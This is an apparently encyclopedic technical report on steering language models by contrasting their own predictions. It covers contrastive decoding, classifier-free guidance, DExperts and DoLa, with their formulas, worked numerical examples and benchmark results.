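# Steering language models with differences between their own predictions

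## What it means to steer with a difference between predictions

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, based on what comes before. If the text begins with an instruction to talk like a small child, simple words become more likely and technical ones less likely, although nothing inside the model has changed. A family of methods measures that shift and exaggerates it as the model writes, without any retraining. Researchers have arrived at this idea several times under different names, the best known being contrastive decoding and classifier-free guidance. They have used it to keep long texts coherent, hold chatbots to an assigned role and reduce toxic output, but also to bypass models' safety training.

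### Logits, softmax and sampling

Language models produce text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the results sum to 1. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because the division cancels it, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.

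A rule then picks a token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. A temperature setting divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. A value below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text until it produces a token that marks the end. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "decoding" for this whole stage between the model's probabilities and the finished text. A small change to the probabilities can have large effects because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next choice.

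Conditioning a model on a prompt means putting the prompt before the rest of the input. Chat systems do this with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. A programmer with access to a model's logits can run the same question after two different system prompts and get two different sets of logits.

### The common formula

Call the prompt, persona or model whose behaviour one wants to strengthen the target condition, and the one to move away from the reference condition. At every step the method computes both predictions for the same text so far, and combines them:

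new logits = target logits + α × (target logits − reference logits)

α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the second term vanishes, leaving ordinary sampling under the target condition. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to two system prompts, with a custom persona as the target and a generic helpful-assistant prompt as the reference. Wang and colleagues use the same expression to define contrastive decoding in general.

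The rule has an equivalent in probabilities. A token's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that all tokens share, and the softmax cancels constants. Write p for a token's probability under the target condition and q for its probability under the reference condition. The new probability is then proportional to

p^(1+α) / q^α, which is the same as p × (p/q)^α

and dividing by the total over all tokens makes the results sum to 1. The logarithm of p/q is the log-ratio. It is positive for tokens that the target condition makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. Where both conditions give a token the same probability, p/q is 1 and the token gets neither a bonus nor a penalty.

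This cancelling explains much of the method's appeal. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a model that learned positive and negative sentiment from film reviews. When that model predicts the next word directly, it favours words such as "cinematic" whichever sentiment it is asked for. Because this preference is common to both conditions, comparing them cancels it and leaves mostly the sentiment.

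Dong and colleagues open with an example in which they asked a chatbot to play a six-year-old and then asked it for the melting point of iron. It answered with the exact figure, 1,538 degrees Celsius. To work through this case with invented numbers, suppose that only three tokens can start the answer.

| Token | Persona prompt (p) | Default prompt (q) | p/q | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
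| "1538" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| "Really" | 0.30 | 0.08 | 3.75 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| "Um" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

At α = 1, we multiply each persona probability by its ratio once, which gives 0.40 for "1538", 1.125 for "Really" and 0.50 for "Um". Dividing each by their total, 2.025, produces the column in the table. At α = 2, we multiply by the ratio twice.

Before any steering, the persona prompt cut the probability of "1538" from 0.90 to 0.60. But "1538" was still the most likely answer, so a greedy decoder would have chosen it with or without the persona. Lowering the temperature makes it even more likely, because a lower temperature amplifies the answers that were already most likely. Halving the temperature squares each probability before renormalizing, which raises "1538" from 0.60 to 0.78. The contrast instead amplifies what the persona changed.

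In the example, "Um" has the highest ratio even though its probability under the persona is only 10%, and it overtakes "Really" as α approaches 4. When α is large enough, the ratio alone determines the ranking, so a token that is nearly impossible under both conditions can rank first. Most implementations therefore add a plausibility limit, which excludes tokens whose target probability is too far below that of the most likely token.

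### One rule, several notations

Papers use conflicting notation for this rule. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the reference prediction and takes γ steps towards the target, which gives p^γ / q^(γ−1). Setting γ = 1 gives the target prediction and larger values go past it, so γ = 1 + α. The paper's common setting of γ = 1.5 is therefore a steering strength of 0.5. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), which is about image models, uses a weight w equal to α.

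The notation in papers on contrastive decoding is the most likely to mislead. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) uses α for the plausibility limit and has no strength setting. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) keeps that α and adds β for the strength, the reverse of how this report uses the two letters. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still follows O'Brien and Lewis's usage.

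A further variant differs in substance. It adds the difference to a third, neutral prediction:

new logits = neutral logits + α × (target logits − reference logits)

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced this form for language models in *DExperts*, using an ordinary model as the neutral one. When α is 0, it returns the neutral model's prediction, so the target condition has no influence until α rises above 0. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OGLS-SD*, write the strength in this variant as γ, which does not equal 1 + α here. The sum becomes the common formula if the neutral prediction is the target prediction, and Sanchez and colleagues' formula, with their γ as the multiplier, if it is the reference prediction.

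| Work | Symbol for strength | In the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | α | α |
| Ho and Salimans | w | α |
| Sanchez and colleagues | γ | 1 + α |
| O'Brien and Lewis | β | α (their α is the plausibility limit β) |
| Li and colleagues | none | their α is the plausibility limit β |
| Liu and colleagues, DExperts | α | α, with a third, neutral prediction |
| Yang and colleagues | γ | α, with a third, neutral prediction |

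### One model or two

In a same-model contrast, one model makes both predictions from different inputs, as in the iron example. *Chain-of-Thought Augmentation with Logit Contrast for Enhanced Reasoning in Language Models* (2024) also uses this type of contrast. Its target prompt contains eight worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and its reference prompt offers less context. Because the model's parameters are the same for both predictions, any difference between the predictions must come from the inputs. The model has to run twice for every token, which Dong and colleagues say roughly doubles the computation.

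A two-model contrast gives two models the same input. Li and colleagues compared a model of 13 billion parameters with one of 125 million from the same family. The difference between the predictions reflects everything that separates the two models, including size and training, so the designer has to choose a pair that differs in the right respect. The models must also share a vocabulary, because otherwise subtracting one list of logits from the other requires extra steps.

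The difference between two models' predictions can also substitute for training. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains this by noting that a tuned model's logits equal the untuned model's logits plus the difference between the two. That difference is unknown for a large model that hasn't been tuned, but a small tuned model and its untuned version may provide an estimate. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tried this with Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They subtracted the logits of the untuned 7-billion-parameter model from those of its chat version, then added the result to the logits of the untuned 70-billion-parameter model.

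Adding the small pair's difference closed 88% of the gap between the large untuned model and its directly tuned chat version, on average across five measures of knowledge, reasoning and safety. The share varied widely by task. On open-ended instructions, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 88.0%, close to the chat model's 90.4%. On arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, which closed roughly half the gap to the chat model's 51.8%. The small pair seems to transfer a chat assistant's style more completely than its skill.

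### How it differs from prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts steering methods by where they intervene. Prompting changes only the input. It takes little computation, but an operator can only describe a persona, not set how firmly the model should keep to it. Fine-tuning changes the parameters through further training. It gives stronger and more stable control, but it takes data and computation, and the result applies only to the model that was trained. Logit contrast changes the model's output scores and leaves its parameters and internal computation unchanged.

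Activation steering is the method most easily confused with this one, because it also subtracts one condition from another and multiplies the difference by a strength. But it does this arithmetic inside the model, on hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces while the model processes a token. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which averages the hidden states at a chosen layer over a set of positive prompts, subtracts the average over a set of negative prompts, and adds a multiple of the resulting vector to that layer's hidden state during generation. The later layers then process the altered state, so the effect on any particular word is indirect.

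In its simplest form, that vector is also fixed in advance, while a logit difference is recomputed at every token. This may matter a good deal, because Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. They also found that popular activation methods fail to reproduce this unevenness and often do worse than prompting. Logit contrast is uneven by design, since the difference is close to zero wherever the two conditions agree. Activation methods may be catching up, though. Heyman and Vandeputte trained one with token-specific strengths that compares well with prompting on two benchmarks, and the method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) matched a system prompt in multi-turn conversations.

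Both approaches share a weakness. *AutoLexSteer* warns that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, and that the vector may encode those differences too. The same must hold for logits, because subtraction removes what the two prompts have in common and amplifies every difference between them, intended or not.

### Where the method came from

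Early work on text mostly tried to control toxicity and sentiment. GeDi uses a class-conditional language model, which is trained on texts preceded by a label such as "positive" or "negative". At each step, Krause and colleagues ran a small model of this kind once with the wanted label and once with the unwanted one, and calculated the probability that each candidate token belonged to text of the wanted class. They then multiplied a larger model's token probabilities by a power of this class probability. The class probability depends on the ratio between the two predictions but cannot exceed 1, so GeDi is closely related to the common formula but is not an instance of it. Speed was a large part of GeDi's appeal. Guiding GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.1 seconds for an earlier method that used a classifier to adjust the model's hidden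 states.

DExperts used separate models instead of labels. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic online comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert), then added the difference between their predictions to those of an unmodified GPT-2 Large, with α = 2. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The unmodified model produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, the expert alone for 46%, and DExperts for about 13%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the difference between the two fine-tuned models rather than from training on non-toxic text.

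These scores come from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier that Liu and colleagues call far from ideal. Human raters saw a smaller effect, judging DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. Success on toxicity also doesn't carry over to every trait. An and colleagues used both older methods as baselines for rewriting text at three reading levels, and GeDi hit the right level 39% of the time and DExperts 35%, hardly better than guessing. DExperts reached 69% on politeness. These figures are probably low, because researchers seldom tune rival methods with the most care.

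In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) compared a single model's ordinary prediction with its prediction after an introduction saying that the text contains, for example, a threat. They scaled down the probability of any word that the introduction made more likely. Their method uses a plain difference of probabilities instead of a log-ratio, and it only penalises words. A word whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 loses about 9% of its probability at their mildest setting, whereas the common formula at α = 1 would make it a hundred times less likely relative to a word whose probability did not change.

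The design is roundabout because asking directly for text without threats requires the model to handle negation, which models of that time did badly. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the strongest setting cut the average rate of six undesirable traits in GPT-2 XL's output, as measured by a classifier, from 39.4% to 17.6%. On a sample of 100 prompts, human annotators found fewer problems than the classifier had, but the rate they found also fell, from 25.2% to 12.7%.

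Guidance in image generation developed separately. Diffusion models produce a picture by removing noise in many steps, and researchers had used a separate image classifier to push each step towards a label such as "malamute". Ho and Salimans replaced the classifier by training one network to work both with and without the label, which they deleted at random during training. They combined the network's two noise estimates as (1 + w) times the labelled one minus w times the unlabelled one. More guidance gave cleaner pictures but less variety. According to *Generative Models* (2026), OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the technique. Sanchez and colleagues applied it to text in 2023 without the special training, because a language model can already predict with or without its prompt.

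## Contrastive decoding with a stronger and a weaker model

Contrastive decoding takes its name from the best-known two-model contrast, which Li and colleagues designed in 2022 to fix two opposite faults in long machine-written texts. A model that always picks the most likely continuation soon repeats itself. When GPT-2 XL wrote this way, 71% of its four-token sequences were repeats, and the much larger GPT-3 still reached 40%. Random sampling avoids this repetition, but one unlucky token can take the text off topic.

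Contrastive decoding takes its target prediction from a large model, the expert, and its reference prediction from a much smaller model in the same family, the amateur.

### The algorithm step by step

At each position in the text, the procedure has four steps.

1. The expert and the amateur each compute a probability for every possible next token.
2. A plausibility limit discards every token whose expert probability is below a fraction β of the expert's highest. Li and colleagues set β to 0.1, so if the top token has a probability of 50%, anything under 5% drops out.
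3. Each surviving token gets its log-ratio, log p − log q, as a score.
4. A beam search looks for the continuation with the highest total score. It keeps the five best partial texts, extends each by one token, and again keeps the best five.

The expert's own ranking only affects which tokens pass the plausibility limit, as with a very large α in the common formula. Among tokens that pass, one with a 6% probability under the expert can score higher than one with 50%.

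The main experiments also limited the amateur's input to the last token of the prompt, while the expert received the whole prompt. The score therefore favored words that depend on the prompt, as well as words to which a larger model gives a higher probability than a smaller one does. The limit seems to have made little difference. When human judges compared texts generated with and without it, 42% found the text generated with it more coherent, and 40% the text generated without it.

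### Why a weaker model's errors are worth subtracting

Small models make many of the same mistakes as large ones, only more often. When a repetitive word ranks first in both predictions, the expert usually gives it less probability than the amateur does and leaves some for better words. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the expert gives a lot of probability to naming them again. It gives the correct continuation, "1961", only 10%, but the amateur gives it much less, so "1961" has the highest log-ratio.

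Averages over Wikipedia text show the same pattern. Repetitive text had by far the highest log-probability under the expert, at −0.79 per token, compared with −3.20 for human-written text. The log-ratio reversed the order, at 0.21 for repetitive text and 0.62 for human text. Ordinary sampled text scored 0.59, so the log-ratio separates repetitive text from human text much better than it separates sampled text from human text.

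However, the amateur is often right, so the method needs a plausibility limit. The word "unicorn" consists of two tokens, and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%. Its log-ratio is therefore close to zero, lower than that of many bad continuations. With β at 0.1, a competing token would need a probability of nearly 10%, but the other tokens share only 1%, so only "orn" passes. The limit also removes nonsense. In the Hawaii example, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the amateur gave it a probability tens of thousands of times smaller, so it had the highest log-ratio of all. Without the limit, the generated text became incoherent.

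### Results on long texts

Li and colleagues gave the models the first 32 words of news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction, and had them write 256 more tokens. They scored the results on three automatic measures. Diversity falls when a text repeats itself. MAUVE estimates how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones, and coherence measures how similar a continuation is in meaning to its prompt. Higher is better on all three. These are the scores on Wikipedia articles for a 13-billion-parameter expert and a 125-million-parameter amateur, both from Meta's OPT family:

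| Decoding method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token every time | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Typical sampling | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive search | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Nucleus sampling, the standard method for such tasks, draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Human judges preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. But for the fluency of stories written by GPT-2 XL, 49% of judgements favoured nucleus sampling and 40% favoured contrastive decoding.

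The quality of the text depended heavily on the size of the amateur. When the same model played both roles, there was nothing to contrast, and the text became highly repetitive. An amateur larger than the expert also gave poor text. The best results came from pairing the largest expert in a family with the smallest amateur, but an amateur can be too weak. Using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, lowered MAUVE to 0.73, compared with more than 0.9 for the recommended pairs. Its mistakes are too crude to resemble the expert's, so subtracting them removes few of the expert's own errors. The method also failed on summarization, where using a small summarizer as the amateur gave worse results than using no amateur at all. Li and colleagues attribute this to both models already doing such a task well, which leaves few shared faults to remove.

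In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, Su and Xu (2022) compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which uses a single model and penalises tokens whose internal representation is too similar to that of earlier tokens. Four graders read pairs of continuations for 150 prompts and preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of comparisons, depending on the type of text. Yet contrastive decoding had the higher MAUVE scores, for example 91% against 78% on Wikipedia articles. Su had helped to invent contrastive search, so the comparison is not fully independent. But the graders came from an outside platform, and the contrastive decoding texts were those released by Li and colleagues, so a careless reimplementation can't explain the result. Contrastive decoding probably beats ordinary sampling on coherence, but its high MAUVE scores are weak evidence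 that readers like it best.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

Li and colleagues offered an intuition for why subtraction helps. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, turned it into a theorem. Suppose that each token's logit changes along a straight line as models in a family grow, with size measured on a logarithmic scale. The amateur and the expert are then two points on that line. Adding α times their difference to the expert's logit means continuing along the line, to the logit of a model that nobody has trained. The size of this hypothetical model is

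expert size × (expert size / amateur size)^α

Chang and colleagues mostly used a pair of models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters. For this pair, α = 0.5 corresponds to a model of about 69 billion parameters, and α = 1 corresponds to one of about 680 billion.

The theorem is stated in terms of the amateur's temperature T, which must be above 1 and is related to the strength by α = 1/(T − 1). Li and colleagues set T to 1.0 and 0.5, so the theorem covers the common formula for any positive α but doesn't strictly cover the original algorithm. It also explains two practical rules. The models should differ widely in size, because a wide gap gives a longer stretch of line from which to extrapolate. They should also come from one family, because otherwise the line also reflects differences in their training data. For example, if the amateur had been trained on more text about one politician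 than the expert had, the contrast would push the output towards that politician's rival.

Extrapolating in a straight line from the amateur to the expert can favor a worse answer. Chang and colleagues give the example of a question whose clues point clearly to bees. Both models give "Bees" a high probability, but the expert also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", a rarer and less accurate answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Bees" has a probability of 0.80 under both models, while "Invertebrates" rises from 0.002 under the amateur to 0.10 under the expert. The plausibility limit is 0.08, so both answers pass. The ratio p/q is 1 for "Bees" and 50 for "Invertebrates". At α = 1, their weights are 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 and 0.10 × 50 = 5, so the worse answer becomes about six times as likely as the obvious one. At α = 0.5, "Bees" stays ahead, but only by 0.80 to 0.71.

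The extrapolation goes wrong because it assumes that a fifty-fold rise will continue. A probability of 0.10 cannot rise fifty-fold again, and in a real larger model it would level off. The method also scores tokens only by how much their probability changes, so "bees" gains nothing from having been likely all along. When Chang and colleagues ran the phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden" through a family of models, with the amateur at T = 1, the method gave the correct next token a probability near zero at every position because the amateur could predict it too.

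Asymptotic probability decoding addresses this problem by replacing the straight line with a curve that flattens. It uses models of intermediate size, as well as the expert and amateur, to estimate the probability that each token's curve approaches as model size grows without limit. Running all these models for every token would be slow, so the amateur is fine-tuned in advance until the usual subtraction yields the estimated limit. During fine-tuning, a small auxiliary network checks whether each estimate is consistent with the probabilities observed at the smaller sizes. Afterward, only the expert and the fine-tuned amateur have to run, so generation takes no more computation than before.

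With the 6.9-billion-parameter expert, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose from 65.8% without any contrast to 67.1% with contrastive decoding and 68.5% with the repair. On a set of science questions, the repair made almost no difference until the prompt included the relevant facts, which made the answers easy. It then helped considerably, as the theory predicts. Results were weaker for other model families. For OPT, the original method did slightly better than the repair on CommonsenseQA. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 expert and an amateur one-eighth its size, plain contrastive decoding gave the correct answers slightly lower probability than the expert alone did on every everyday-knowledge test. The assumption of a steady trend can also fail, since the 13-billion-parameter OPT model was often worse at these questions than the 6.7-billion-parameter one.

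### Tests on reasoning and factual recall

In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis added the expert's logits back into the score, which gives the common formula, and tested it on problems with definite answers. The expert was Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the amateur was usually a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 57.7% at α = 0.25, slightly above the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The gain depended on prompts that asked for step-by-step working. There was no gain on MATH, a much harder set, where the expert solved only about one problem in ten with or without the contrast.

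The reason for the gain is less clear. In a sample of 100 problems, the contrast increased arithmetic errors from four to eight but reduced misunderstandings from 24 to 21 and missing steps from 22 to 20. These differences are too small to be conclusive. In an analysis of 26,000 solutions, the contrast made the model copy less from the question.

Factual recall got slightly worse. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science. Smaller experts also did worse on everyday-knowledge questions. Chang and colleagues' account suggests that this is because a small model may already predict well-known facts.

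The choice of amateur could also undo the reasoning gain. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered GSM8K accuracy to 49.9%, but a copy of the same model taken 10% of the way through training raised it to 57.0%. So the amateur's parameter count seems to matter less than how capable it is.

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports much less favourable results with the same 65-billion-parameter expert. A 7-billion-parameter amateur cut its GSM8K accuracy from 51.2% to 44.0%. Chuang and colleagues also tried several other amateurs, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, on experts of four sizes. Only one combination beat the expert alone, by about one percentage point. These amateurs came from projects outside the LLaMA family proper, whereas O'Brien and Lewis had a matching small model whose parameters were never public. Chuang and colleagues also used Li and colleagues' original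 method, which has no setting for a milder contrast. Either difference might explain the gap. For anyone without a well-matched small model, *DoLa*'s results are probably the better guide to what to expect.

### Contrasting the layers of one model

Chuang and colleagues' own method, DoLa, needs no second model because it uses the expert's earlier layers as the amateur. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one feeds the component that turns hidden states into logits. Applying that component to an earlier layer gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. For a question about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is likely at every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the later layers. Subtracting an early prediction from the final one therefore favours "Olympia".

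For each token, DoLa selects the early layer, from a preselected range, whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. It then applies the plausibility limit and scores the remaining tokens by the log-ratio of the two layers' probabilities. Generation takes only 1% to 8% longer because DoLa reuses computation that the model performs anyway.

With the 65-billion-parameter model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 51.2% to 54.0%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 34.8% to 49.2%. Much of the TruthfulQA gain came from the model replying "I have no comment" much less often, and the share of truthful answers rose only from 50.2% to 54.3%. Contrasting two models had the opposite effect, raising the share of questions to which the 33-billion-parameter model gave that reply from 38% to 63%. The prompt suggested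 the reply, and Chuang and colleagues suspect that the expert followed the suggestion more readily than the amateur, so that the subtraction amplified this tendency as well as the expert's knowledge.

DoLa made a small GPT-2 model far worse at picking factual completions, apparently because the layers of small models differ too little in what they encode. Chang and colleagues found that DoLa did worse than nucleus sampling on open-ended factual writing.

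### Use and standing in 2025 and 2026

The field's reference works now routinely cover contrastive decoding. Wang and colleagues treat it as one of three modern families of decoding methods, whose uses include reducing false statements and tying a model's answers more closely to an image. Researchers have also used the contrast in training. *LightReasoner* (2025) uses differences between an expert and an amateur model to improve the expert's reasoning, and *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a model before and after fine-tuning to produce training texts for other models.

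The usual complaints about contrastive decoding concern the second model, the amateur. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists doubled computation and sensitivity to the choice of amateur among the drawbacks. Computation doubles only when the two models are the same size, and O'Brien and Lewis's small amateur added about 3%. But the amateur has to run for every token, and the smallest model in a current family is often not that small relative to the expert. Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025) argue in *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* that any single amateur shows only some of the expert's faults, so they combine several, which adds more computation.

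*Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recovered much of the lost speed. A lightweight component drafts several tokens ahead, and the expert and amateur then check the whole draft in parallel. Earlier versions of this idea used the amateur to write the draft. Here the drafting component imitates the expert alone, and the amateur is used only for the check. This made generation 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast on average without changing the distribution of the output. The method works partly because the contrast is usually weak, so a good imitation of the expert is often close enough. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, the probabilities that the expert and amateur gave the top-ranked token differed by less than a factor of e at 81% of positions.

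Other recent variants use only one model. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes one method, for models that take audio input, that obtains the amateur's prediction by withholding the audio, so the contrast favours words that depend on the sound. *LoopCD* (2026) adapts DoLa's idea to models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, and contrasts later passes with earlier ones.

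The most serious recent challenge to contrastive decoding comes from *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), which examined models that answer questions about images and sometimes describe objects that are not there. In free-form answers, the subtraction contributed nothing to the improvement, which came entirely from the plausibility limit making sampling behave more like greedy decoding.

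That criticism doesn't apply to O'Brien and Lewis's main results on reasoning. They used greedy decoding with and without the contrast, and a plausibility limit alone can't change a greedy choice, because the most likely token always passes. Their gains must therefore have come from the subtraction. But they measured these gains mainly on LLaMA models from 2023 without instruction tuning, and left open whether larger, tuned models would benefit too.

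## Classifier-free guidance with and without the prompt

Classifier-free guidance contrasts one model's predictions with and without the prompt, so it doesn't need the second model that contrastive decoding usually requires. The name comes from image generation, where guidance originally relied on a separate classifier.

### From a classifier to a ratio

Suppose that a model without any prompt gives a text x the probability P(x), and that we want texts that fit a condition c. Classifier guidance multiplies P(x) by a classifier's estimate of how probable the condition is given the text, raised to a power γ:

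P(x) × P(c | x)^γ

At γ = 0 the condition has no effect, and above 1 the classifier's evidence counts more than once. Bayes' rule rewrites the classifier's estimate in terms of the generating model's own probabilities:

P(c | x) = P(c) × P(x | c) / P(x)

P(c) is the same for every text, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Substituting the rest gives

P(x) × (P(x | c) / P(x))^γ = P(x | c)^γ / P(x)^(γ−1)

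The result no longer contains a classifier and is the common formula with the prompted prediction as the target, the unprompted prediction as the reference, and α = γ − 1.

Sanchez and colleagues illustrate the effect with the prompt "Today in France". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is naming a holiday and gives "Christmas" a probability of 0.30 with or without the prompt, while the prompt raises "Bastille Day" from 0.01 to 0.10. At γ = 1, "Christmas" is three times as likely. At γ = 1.5, the weight of "Bastille Day" becomes 0.10 × √10, or about 0.32, while that of "Christmas" stays at 0.30. At γ = 2, the weight of "Bastille Day" is 1.0, more than three times that of "Christmas". The rule acts on one token at a time and renormalizes at every step, so finished texts do not follow the whole-text formula exactly.

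The same team compared guidance with FUDGE, which steers each token with a trained classifier. With GPT-2 and the prompt "Don't be mean", guidance improved a toxicity classifier's score by 0.523, against 0.045 for FUDGE, and ran about 100 times faster. The gap in quality looks suspiciously large, because the classifier that scored the texts also steered FUDGE, which should have given FUDGE an advantage. The team may have set up FUDGE badly.

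### What the reference prediction leaves out

An image model trained only with captions can't predict reliably without one, so Ho and Salimans had to delete labels at random during training. Language models already learn to predict without a prompt, because they train on windows of limited length and often have to predict words whose earlier context is missing.

The reference pass omits the prompt but still needs some input, so in the benchmark tests it started from the prompt's last token. Both passes then received each token of the answer as it was generated. With a 200-token prompt, the first answer token comes from comparing a prediction based on 200 tokens with one based on a single token. For the fiftieth, the counts are 249 and 50. An answer contains a good deal of information about its question, so the contrast between the two passes probably weakens as the answer gets longer.

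To see which words guidance favours, Sanchez and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by log-ratio while a model continued "The dragon flew over Paris, France". Words about dragons and cathedrals ranked near the top, while "Queensland", "1913" and "hostages" ranked near the bottom. Some junk, such as the fragment "ukong", also ranked near the top, as usually happens when words are ranked by the ratio alone.

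Guidance also narrows the model's choices. On about 33,000 prompts, γ = 1.5 lowered average entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the vocabulary, from 5.4 to 4.7. A lower temperature would also reduce entropy, but without changing the ranking of tokens. Guidance changed the ranking so much that only about half of the likely tokens stayed the same. An instruction-tuned version of the same model had similar entropy but mostly different likely tokens, and was closer to ordinary prompting than to guidance.

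### Gains and losses on short answers

Sanchez and colleagues tested fifteen models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families on nine benchmarks, most of which need an answer of only a token or two. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the smallest and largest LLaMA models:

| Benchmark | Task | 7B, γ = 1 | 7B, γ = 1.5 | 65B, γ = 1 | 65B, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 73.6 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 84.0 |
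| SciQ | Science questions | 66.3 | 75.4 | 95.1 | 96.6 |
| ARC, easy | School science | 52.5 | 58.9 | 79.7 | 84.2 |
| ARC, challenge | Harder school science | 41.5 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 73.0 | 76.9 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 77.4 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 82.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 73.1 | 71.8 | 84.8 | 83.0 |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 67.1 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
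| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 56.0 | 52.7 | 73.3 | 71.8 |

LAMBADA suits the method unusually well because the missing word depends on the whole passage, and a reference pass given only the last token has almost no information about it. The guided 7B model scored higher than Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM (77.9%). But PaLM ran without guidance, and LLaMA-65B also outscored PaLM without guidance.

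Guidance lowered WinoGrande scores for all fifteen models and BoolQ accuracy for all four LLaMA models. On TriviaQA, the smallest models gained slightly, but every model with 2.8 billion parameters or more got worse. The paper therefore overstates the gains when it describes them as consistent except on WinoGrande and the harder ARC questions, exceptions for which it reports no known explanation. Contrastive decoding also lowered TriviaQA scores, so the two methods may share a weakness. A rare name has a very low probability without the question, so even a slight increase when the question is added gives it a large ratio, whether or not it is the right answer.

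### Reasoning and code

Sanchez and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AQuA, with two chat models, WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B. Mild guidance raised both accuracy and the share of solutions that ended in an answer the grading program could read. Above γ = 1.5, the answers stayed readable but accuracy dropped. Some of the gain from mild guidance may therefore have come from more readable answers rather than better reasoning.

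Code shows the same split between form and correctness. In one test, CodeGen-350M, a small model for writing Python, had to complete a function that draws a red square and returns it as an array of a given type. Out of 1,600 attempts, 289 returned the right type without guidance and 546 did at γ = 2. Yet at that same strength the model became worse at writing programs that work. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks with automatic tests, it produced these results (pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves):

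| γ | pass@1, temperature 0.2 | pass@100, temperature 0.2 | pass@100, temperature 0.6 | pass@100, temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 29.4% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% | 25.5% | 22.5% |
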